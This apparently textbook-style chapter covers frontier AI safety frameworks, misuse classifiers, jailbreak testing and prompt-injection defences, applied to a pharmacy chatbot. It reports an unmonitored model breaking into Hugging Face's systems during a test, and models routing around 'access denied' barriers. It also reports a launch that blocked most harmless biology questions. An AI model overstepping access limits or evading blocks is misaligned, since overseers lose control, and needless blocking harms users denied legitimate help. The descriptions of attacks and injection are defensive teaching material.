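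On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a then-unreleased model. It had reached that view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. As its safety margin requires, it tightened security at once instead of waiting for proof. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September.

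The evidence came partly from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score might partly reflect memory, because descriptions of known flaws can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra ran code of its choice far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, and wrote much less text to do so. It also found and used two unreported flaws during the test.

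Experts then set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in the browser and linked them into an attack. When the browser opened a single file, the attack broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control. These results matter more than the benchmark scores because the threshold concerns unknown flaws, and success on a benchmark of known flaws is only indirect evidence that a model might find unknown ones.

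The expert tests bear mainly on the condition about finding and exploiting flaws, which OpenAI paraphrases when it summarises its finding. That condition requires success against "many" critical systems, but the published account describes one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to use judgment to extrapolate from two systems to many. Its conclusion is still fairly credible, since browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software. The rating also obliged the company to spend time and money on safeguards, which gave it a reason not to overstate the danger, although a dangerous rating also advertises a powerful model.

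It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development. It stopped the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements and let other work continue. It also paused some training for two weeks, which Fortune (2026) describes as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety concerns. The rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day as its first finding. If those controls meet that requirement, a partial pause was enough, but OpenAI itself decides whether they do. It later judged its safeguards sufficient to release Astra, with tighter limits on who could use the most advanced cyber abilities.

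Tying safeguards to measured ability has a more basic weakness: if a developer underestimates a model, the model goes without safeguards it needs. Earlier that summer, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

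OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations with tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also promised a revised framework that covers training as well as release. The September rating of Astra still used the 2025 thresholds. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards stage by stage, from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse after release.

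### Companies that grade themselves

The main criticism of these frameworks is that one company writes the thresholds, tests its own models, judges the results and can change the text afterwards. Anthropic, for example, revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. A company meets this threshold if AI-driven research produces, or looks set to produce, two years' worth of progress in one year. The July revision excluded cases where overall progress holds steady only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

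According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Both statements are accurate, but readers of the public version could not have known how close the figure was to 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an investor filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders cannot check this because the forecasts are not public.

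Anthropic tightened its definition and then declared the threshold met anyway, so this episode does not fit the simplest version of the criticism, in which a company always concludes that it is just below the threshold. But the declaration had lighter consequences than it would have had under the original policy. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold makes the company's own plans apply and requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, but does not by itself require a pause.

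Companies have also relaxed rules that they found hard to follow. In its notes on past revisions, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the policy's first year. It completed one round of tests three days late, then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse. Some of its tests also left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, which can lead to underestimates. To its credit, Anthropic found and published these lapses itself, but nobody outside the company could have objected at the time.

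Internal checks also depend on having people to carry them out. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Another objection is that Google may count it in favour of a release that another public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, since a criminal could use that model instead. This is reasonable for a single release, but two companies with equally dangerous models could each point to the other, and neither would ever have to improve. Anthropic allows similar reasoning, but when that reasoning plays a major role in a decision, the board and an independent trust must both approve, and the company must still acknowledge a high level of risk in absolute terms. Being safer than a rival may not be enough in any case,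 since one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

The companies reply that strict promises made alone could leave the world less safe. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. Google holds that some costly protections do little for society unless every leading developer adopts them. Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

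The reply is more convincing about pausing research than about safeguards on a released model. A company can block requests for help with weapons and still compete, and Anthropic plans to keep those protections whatever other developers do. Its conditional promises may seldom apply, because it expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold. It also concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, has not yet arisen. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough, a solution that the criticism of self-grading also supports. Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework, but this is a weaker requirement than outside approval.

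### What the pharmacy can copy

The companies leave harms such as a wrong dose of paracetamol to usage policies and other safety work. OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria: there is a plausible path to the harm, tests can measure the ability behind it, the harm is severe, it was not possible with the tools of 2021, and it is immediate or irreversible. The wrong dose given to a four-year-old meets three of these but fails on severity, because it does not injure thousands of people, and on novelty, because parents could find wrong doses on websites long before chatbots. A provider could therefore follow its framework fully and still supply the model behind a dangerous pharmacy chatbot.

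The method is still useful on a small scale. The pharmacy cannot measure whether a model could help build a weapon, so it should rely on the provider's system card, the document that reports a released model's tests and safeguards. But much of what its chatbot can do comes from the tools and data the pharmacy connects to it. The pharmacy can treat each new connection as a threshold and require working safeguards before anyone switches it on. This is easier than the provider's task because the pharmacy can remove an ability by disconnecting a tool.

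| New ability | Path to harm | Safeguard required first | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from leaflets | Parent follows an adult dose for a child | Approved text only; otherwise a pharmacist replies | A test question about a child brings up an adult leaflet |
| Looks up orders | Stranger learns what a customer takes | Lookup works only for the logged-in account | A test reply contains any detail from another account |
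| Issues refunds | Customer repeats a false claim | Cap on refunds; staff approve repeat claims | Monthly losses pass £2,000 |
| Reads photographs of prescriptions | Hidden text in an image steers the model | No refunds in a conversation that contains an image | A harmless instruction in a test image changes the reply |

The refund figure works like Google's alert threshold. If the pharmacy can tolerate losses of £3,000 a month, reviews them monthly, and could see them grow by £1,000 between reviews, it has to act when they reach £2,000. No number of injuries from wrong doses for children is tolerable, so the pharmacy has to treat an error in testing as the warning, before a customer is involved.

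The pharmacy should also test the chatbot both with and without its safeguards, as Google does. Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong dose in 30 of 1,000 test questions without them and in none with them. Comparing the two results would show that customers depend on a single filter to block these errors, so the pharmacy would want a backup in case it fails. The pharmacy should repeat both tests whenever the provider changes the model, since a new version may behave differently with the same instructions.

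For the two entries in its register that could kill someone, the pharmacy can write a short safety case in which the chief pharmacist explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, what evidence supports this, and what would change the conclusion. Someone who did not build the chatbot and gains nothing from an early launch should be able to reject the safety case. The pharmacy should also record its thresholds in the dated register before it sees the test results. This makes it harder to lower them quietly the week before release, although the pharmacy is still judging its own chatbot.

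The pharmacy should leave out only one part of the frameworks, the comparison with rivals. Blocking a criminal's request may achieve little if another company's model would give the same help. But a mother who asks this pharmacy about her child's medicine relies on its answer, and a wrong answer is no less harmful because other chatbots are careless.

The provider's safeguards against severe harm can also interrupt ordinary work. OpenAI warns that its monitoring of Astra may sometimes flag legitimate activity, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and that a task running through the API will then stop. If the pharmacy's chatbot used such a model, it might stop after looking up an order but before issuing the refund. The pharmacy's own program would need to detect the unfinished task and pass it to staff.

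## Refusal training and filters against misuse

A model provider that finds a dangerous ability in its model has four ways to keep people from misusing it. The provider can leave material out of the training data, train the model to withhold some answers, run classifiers on conversations as they happen, and review conversations afterwards. The pharmacy also needs its own classifiers and reviews to catch misuse that a provider would not look for.

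### Leaving material out of training

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training texts and reinforcement learning exercises for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding. It released the model in October 2026 through its own apps and API, and planned to make the parameters available for anyone to download by 4 November. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the unfiltered data.

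The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, so the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next. One likely reason for this modest effect is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing it, and Moonshot wanted to keep that skill. Another is that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it probably retained whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

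The cut achieved Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do in cyberattacks. Moonshot reports that a downloadable rival from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. The released K3.1 Pro did not beat that score, though the unfiltered version would have.

Filtering training data matters most for downloadable models because the other safeguards depend on the provider's control. A provider cannot monitor or suspend people who run a model on their own computers. Those people can also remove the model's refusal training. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) examines this problem. Filtering is of little use for information about medicines, because a model that had never read about overdoses could not warn a parent about one.

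### Refusing, or answering the safe part

For years, providers mostly trained models to either answer or refuse each request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this approach is brittle because the decision can depend on how the request is worded, although the danger lies in the answer. They asked o3, an older OpenAI model, for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance in two different wordings. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering calculation and refused when the request sounded more like a plan.

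OpenAI's alternative, which it introduced with GPT-5, trains the model to make its reply as helpful as the safety rules allow. The model first learns from example answers to choose among three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then refines the choice. One scoring model rates each reply's safety and another rates its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

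Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot why he can buy only a few packs of a decongestant, and what people make from it. Criminals can turn some decongestants into illegal drugs, so many countries limit sales. The scores here are invented:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making the drug | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
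| The purchase limit and the reason for it | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

This works because OpenAI multiplies the scores. If it added them instead, the dangerous reply would total 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would favor the refusal only slightly.

OpenAI changed its written policy to match. The test is now whether the reply would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing. For example, the model may now describe in broad terms how car thieves work. It should still refuse if a user states an intention to hurt someone, even when the information is harmless in itself.

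Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. Automated graders and human reviewers both assessed the replies. Replies became safer on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a good or a bad purpose, and stayed about as safe on openly malicious ones. The remaining failures were less severe, and the safe replies were more helpful. The best evidence comes from comparing two models that differed only in their safety training, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, improving the content of refusals without changing which prompts the model refuses.

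### What a refusal rate leaves open

OpenAI has also trained its models to withstand jailbreaks. In its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got past the model's training was therefore about a fifth as large for Astra.

The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over earlier GPT models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from attacker models instructed to defeat those earlier models, so their low scores are expected. However, half the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Good results on that half suggest that Astra learned something more general than how to recognise particular attacks.

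A rate per request is also a poor guide to how often someone who keeps trying will succeed. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because some requests fail however often a user repeats them, and a determined attacker learns from each refusal. OpenAI therefore runs a second kind of test, in which an automated attacker adapts over several messages and the model passes only if every attempt fails.

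OpenAI ran these system card tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public product, so an attacker would face more obstacles in practice. The refusal rate for harmful requests is informative only alongside how often the model refuses harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both measures.

### Training a classifier from a written policy

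A classifier can catch what the model's own training misses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains one from a written policy, called a constitution, that lists both forbidden and permitted content. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the policy forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals and permits listing common medications. The permitted content matters because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples tends to flag anything on a similar subject.

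A language model without refusal training then writes thousands of requests and replies for each category. Software translates and rephrases these examples and wraps some of them in known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier learns to recognise the content in any form. Anthropic adds harmless questions and answers from contractors and trains a smaller language model on all the labelled examples to distinguish harmful from harmless content. When the policy changes, Anthropic can generate new examples and train again.

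An input classifier scores the user's message before the model answers. An output classifier scores the reply as the model writes it, estimating after each token whether the complete reply will be harmful. This lets users start reading at once instead of waiting for the finished text to be checked. If the score passes a set level, the system stops the reply mid-sentence.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifier-protected model and offered rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most dangerous questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions at even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report looked like a success until Anthropic traced it to a programming error in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after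 the classifier had correctly flagged a reply.

That early version also refused many harmless requests. An improved version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 successors

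*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two general weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless text, or get the model to disguise its reply so that it looked innocent to a classifier that read only the output. These tricks also made the model's answers less accurate. On a hard science test, one cut accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

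To fix this, Anthropic gave one classifier both sides of the conversation. This "exchange classifier" used 50% more computing than the older pair, so Anthropic put a less demanding check, a linear probe, in front of it. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of intermediate numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harm score. Because the model has to compute those numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computing. In one example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

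The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the exchange classifier. The final score combines the two, with slightly more weight on the probe.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Separate input and output classifiers | Probe on everything, exchange classifier on suspicious cases |
| Attacks | Success rate of automated jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4% | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts |
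| Refusals in real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% in total |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The large reduction in computation is easy to verify, while the other improvements need more careful interpretation. Anthropic says the refusal rate fell by 87%, which is correct relative to the figure published in 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so the new architecture accounts for a drop of about a third.

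The evidence on attacks is even weaker. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in the rebuilt older system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would find between three and four in 198,000 attempts. If the new system were no better, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Paid testers also found no universal jailbreak in a version between these two, which used a small external classifier instead of the probe, but experts outside the programme later found some with automated tools and a lot of effort.

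The pharmacy cannot build a probe, because providers don't normally expose a model's internal numbers through the API. It can instead use a guard model, a ready-made classifier for chatbot conversations. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known one, and *Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) gives it as an example of a model that can grade whether replies are safe. Google's ShieldGemma does a similar job. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies the developer's own written policy without further training. All three are free to download.

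Guard models mostly come with general categories such as violence and sexual content, which don't cover false refund claims or bulk purchases of decongestants. The pharmacy would have to write its own list of permitted and forbidden requests, as Anthropic does, and test the classifier on real customer questions. The permitted list should be longer, since most of those questions mention drugs, doses or side effects.

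### Reviewing whole conversations

Classifiers that run during a conversation have to be fast, which limits how much they can examine. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic put slower checks behind them. The plan had four layers:

- Access controls adapt the safeguards to the people using the model.
- Real-time classifiers check requests and replies.
- Asynchronous monitoring analyses conversations in more depth, without making the user wait. A cheap model scans them and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one.
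- Jailbreak detection looks for new ways around the other layers and triggers a rapid repair.

Slower review is useful because intent may show only over several messages. In the pharmacy's threat model, a self-described nurse spreads her questions over three messages, and a real nurse or a worried relative might ask any one of them. Belaire and colleagues argue that a single message cannot establish what a user wants. In their method, the model writes several guesses about the user's aim at every turn, a small scoring component rates them, and the model bases its reply on one of the better-rated guesses. The method outperformed other defences in their tests, but they had to simulate the longer conversations because the standard test collections contain only single messages.

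OpenAI combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. It also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so one person can get a fuller answer than another to the same question.

A review that finishes after the chatbot has replied cannot undo that reply, but it can stop the next one or alert staff to an account that keeps returning with the same false claim. The pharmacy also has to store conversations to review them, and many reveal what medicines a customer takes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system for business customers that keeps the records in the business's own cloud storage, where its own staff do any human review by default. That protects privacy, but a small pharmacy would have to find staff to do the reviews.

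### Why most flags are wrong

Because harmful messages are rare, even an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 messages a day and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that detects 95% of harmful messages catches 95. If its false positive rate is 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so only about 1.9% of its flags are correct.

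A second, stricter check on the flagged messages can increase the share of flags that are correct. Suppose it also detects 95% of the harmful messages that reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. This false positive rate has to be higher than it would be on ordinary traffic, because the first classifier has already mistaken these harmless messages for harmful ones. The second check flags 90 harmful messages and 100 harmless ones, so 47% of the remaining flags are correct. However, the system misses five more harmful messages, since a message now has to trigger both checks.

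The developer can recover most of that loss by making the first check more sensitive. If it now flags 5% of harmless messages and 99% of harmful ones, about 50,000 messages go to the second check. Most of the additional messages are easy to clear, so the final number of false flags might stay around 100.

| Design | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
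| One check | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| The same check, then a stricter one | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| A more sensitive check, then the stricter one | 94 | 100 | 48% |

Anthropic's 2026 system works on the same principle. Its probe can flag 5.5% of traffic because a flag leads only to closer examination, and the system ultimately refuses 0.05% of traffic.

The developer should work out how often flags are correct before deciding what a flag triggers. If only 1.9% are correct, suspending accounts automatically would punish about 53 innocent customers for every guilty one. If 47% are correct, it is reasonable to have staff briefly review each case, and 190 cases a day are manageable for an application of this size. The pharmacy is much smaller, with 200,000 medicine questions a year. A false positive rate of 0.5% would block about 1,000 legitimate questions a year, or nearly three a day, which its pharmacists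 could answer themselves.

### Layers that miss the same attacks

Developers often justify using several imperfect layers by multiplying their miss rates. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, together they would miss only 0.1%. This holds only if the misses are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

Safety layers such as refusal training and input classifiers seldom fail independently. They often come from similar models and similar training examples, so they share blind spots. If the policy behind them omits some kind of harm, all of them will let it through. A disguise that hides a request from the input classifier may also hide it from the person who later reviews the conversation. Attackers make these shared failures more likely by changing a message until it gets past every layer.

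Multiplying the miss rates of three layers underestimates the risk if even a few attacks can evade all of them. Suppose 5% of attacks use a disguise that no layer can detect, and each layer also misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks, so each misses 10% overall. If those other misses are independent, about 5% of attacks get past all three layers, fifty times the 0.1% that multiplication gives. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this, because each would still miss 10% of attacks.

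Cunningham and colleagues found that, on recorded jailbreak attempts, the scores of two external classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a probe and an external classifier. Combining the probe with one external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, and it used less computation. The probe had learned from the same examples as the external classifiers, so its advantage probably came from reading the model's internal activations instead of the text.

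The pharmacy should therefore prefer safeguards that work in different ways. A second guard model would probably miss many of the same false refund claims as the first, but a cap on refunds applies however the message is worded. Similarly, limits on what the chatbot can do still hold if a prompt injection gets past every filter.

### The cost of blocking legitimate questions

The single check in the calculation above blocks about 53 harmless messages for every harmful one it catches. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed message could do and what a wrongly blocked person loses. Turning away 53 students is reasonable if a miss could help someone build a biological weapon, but not to prevent refund fraud, where the loss is the price of a parcel. Blocking questions about medicines can itself do harm, because a parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets needs an answer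 immediately.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. The model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and people with bad intentions can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while the classifier improved. Blocked requests went to a less capable model instead of being refused, which made each mistaken block less disruptive.

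The block still caught people asking about symptoms or laboratory results. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. This means fewer than 5% of sessions did, compared with 0.05% of requests for the classifiers described in January. These figures are not directly comparable because a session can contain many requests. But the policy had also become far broader, and a classifier with a broad policy will stop many harmless requests even if it applies that policy perfectly.

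In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, which is less informative than a measured detection rate. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional researchers gained little until they could apply for vetted access.

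Fable 5.1 interrupts users of Anthropic's coding tool over cybersecurity about 60% less often than the previous version did, partly because Anthropic now lets it search for software flaws, though not develop ways to exploit them. The rest of the reduction came from telling harmless and harmful requests apart more accurately. Allowing these searches was sensible because people who defend software need to find its flaws. If the model turns them away, those flaws stay open to attackers who use other tools.

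Belaire and colleagues cite research suggesting that more safety training worsens the conflict between helpfulness and safety. Results from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest this is avoidable. With any one classifier, a developer can catch more harm only by flagging more harmless messages. A clearer policy and better training examples produce a different classifier, which can catch more harm and flag fewer harmless messages. The pharmacy should therefore rewrite its policy and test it again before it settles for blocking more customers.

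Customers also need to know when a safeguard has acted. Anthropic at first kept one group of Fable 5's safeguards invisible, reasoning that users could probe visible ones for weaknesses and that hidden ones could be narrower. The company soon apologised, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and made the switch to another model visible. Its API now returns a reason when it refuses a flagged request. The pharmacy's software can use this to pass the customer to a pharmacist, so that a question about a child's medicine does not end in an unexplained refusal.

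## Limiting what the application can read and do

Refusal training and filters work only when they detect an attack, so a developer also needs limits that hold when an attack succeeds. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 advice is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's ability to tell which instructions to follow. The developer should therefore restrict what the model may do and where its output can go. ReversingLabs reports that the OWASP project's leaders wrote that developers should stop trying to build a model that nobody can manipulate and instead ensure that manipulating it doesn't break anything critical.

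### Why planted text works

Labels in the model's input mark where the developer's instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved documents begin. The model processes these labels as tokens, like the rest of the input, so they make some replies more likely but don't enforce a separation between these parts.

Grammar doesn't separate instructions from data either. A leaflet that says "do not take with alcohol" contains an instruction, which the chatbot should pass on to the user. An email asking someone to pay an invoice into a new account may be a routine request or a fraud. Telling which requires knowing who wrote the text and what the user wants done with it, and the text may give false information about both.

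Planted text is dangerous because an assistant acts with its user's permissions. In an example from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a spam email gets an email assistant to collect the private contents of its owner's inbox and forward them to the sender. An attack can also alter the user's task instead of replacing it. For example, a line in a product review could give a false returns address without looking like a command to a computer.

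### Training models to rank their sources

OpenAI trains its models to favour the developer's messages over other text by training them against attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. In OpenAI's own tests, its Astra model resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions and 99.79% of attacks hidden in other people's content. The earlier model resisted 96.23% of the hidden attacks.

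Those percentages count single attempts by an attacker that OpenAI also uses in training. Other tests are less reassuring. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, tried 1,810 selected attacks on OpenAI's models and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for up to 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6. *INFUSE* (2026) tested models from several companies without added defences, and *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tested a DeepSeek agent in 14,560 runs.

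| Test | System | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, September | GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | 15 | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| Anthropic, February, coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 0% |
| Anthropic, February, operating a screen | Claude Opus 4.6, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| *INFUSE*, October | Average of several model families | 1 | 19.6% |
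| DeepSeek assessment, August | DeepSeek's agent | 1 | 5.3% or 5.6%, depending on the grader |

The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the attacks and tasks differ. Even the same attacker can be more dangerous to some models than to others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says comparisons between models need caution because Gray Swan's automated attacker was trained against Claude models.

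A low attack success rate can also mean that a model is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.1% of the time against the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. But the small model completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, compared with 76% for the larger one. Weakness may also explain why the much smaller GPT-5-Nano did better than GPT-5 in *INFUSE*.

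The number of attempts matters most for the pharmacy, because an attacker has to plant a review only once, and the attack gets another chance to work every time a customer asks about that product.

Application developers can't retrain the model, but they can mark outside text as untrusted in the prompt, a technique called spotlighting. It is easy to add but achieves little. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), it lowered the success rate of attacks from 11.1% to 8.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 23.2% to 22.1% on DeepSeek V3.1, and made no real difference on Kimi K2.5. A written warning to the model did no better in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026). After ten attempts, a very small model had followed the planted text over 99% of the time, with or without the warning. A larger model would probably follow it less often, but the pharmacy shouldn't rely on a sentence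 in its prompt to protect money or medical records.

### Narrow tools and the customer's own rights

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task needs. OWASP applies it to the number of tools, what each tool can do and the permissions it has. The pharmacy's first order-lookup tool returned a customer's whole record. A narrower one returns only the status and delivery date of a single order, so an attacker who manipulates the model can't use the tool to get past prescriptions.

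The access rights a tool uses matter as much as the data it returns. The pharmacy's server connects to the database with a password that gives access to every customer's account. If the model supplies the customer's name or number, anyone who can manipulate the model can read other customers' orders. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential doesn't show which actions someone has authorised. The remedy is for the server to take the customer's identity from the login, so that the model can supply only an order number in the tool call. If the order belongs to someone else, the query returns nothing.

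Search needs the same check. Each stored passage should carry a record of who may read it, and the search component should remove any passages the user may not read before passing text to the model. Telling the model to keep a passage confidential is much weaker, because a cleverly worded question may still get the model to reveal it. A carer may need to know when a parcel will arrive but have no right to see what else the patient takes, so the pharmacy has to record which rights each patient has granted their carer.

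### The refund tool in pounds

In the pharmacy's first design, the refund tool accepts whatever amount and bank account the model gives it. The account that pays refunds holds £40,000, so one deceived model could send all of it to a stranger. The pharmacy then moves the decision into ordinary code, which checks each refund call before any money moves:

1. The order exists, belongs to the logged-in customer, is less than 30 days old and has had no refund.
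2. The amount is no more than the customer paid, and no more than £50.
3. The money goes back to the card that paid for the order.
4. All automatic refunds that day, including this one, come to no more than £400.

Anything that fails a check goes to staff. The next table shows the most the pharmacy could lose in a day if the model approved every request. There are 600 recent orders, worth £30 each on average, and none is above £50. All the figures are invented.

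| What the code enforces | Largest loss in a day | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £40,000 | One refund of the whole balance |
| A £50 limit | £40,000 | 800 refunds of £50 |
| A £50 limit and a matching order | £18,000 | Refunds on all 600 orders |
| A £50 limit, a matching order and the daily cap | £400 | Refunds until the cap is reached |

The limit on each refund does not limit total losses by itself, because the model can call the tool again. Requiring a matching order greatly reduces what one dishonest customer can take, but only the daily cap limits the damage from a fault that affects everyone, such as a new model version that refunds anybody who mentions a parcel. If staff check the refunds every working morning, a fault that starts on a Friday costs at most £1,200 before they see it on Monday, which is within the £3,000 a month the pharmacy can tolerate.

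The code has to check the cap and record the refund in a single step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both be approved against the same remaining £30. The rules also have to cover every way the chatbot can give customers money or credit. When OpenAI put barriers such as an "access denied" error in front of its models, Astra looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%. If the pharmacy's chatbot could also issue vouchers, it might offer one when the rules blocked a refund.

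None of these rules verifies that a parcel went missing, so a customer who lies about a £30 order can still get £30. Honest refunds also count towards the cap, so when a courier loses a vanload of parcels, many customers will have to wait for staff.

Computing costs need caps too. OWASP recommends limiting how many requests one source can make in a given time. Conversation length should also be limited because the application resends earlier messages with every request. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, ten rounds send 55,000 tokens to the model in total, and forty rounds send 820,000, nearly fifteen times as many. The pharmacy can limit the rounds in a conversation, the tool calls per question and the total spent each day. When someone reaches a limit, the page should still show how to contact a pharmacist. Otherwise, a stranger could use up the daily budget with automated requests and cut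 off a parent who needs help.

### Leaks through the reply

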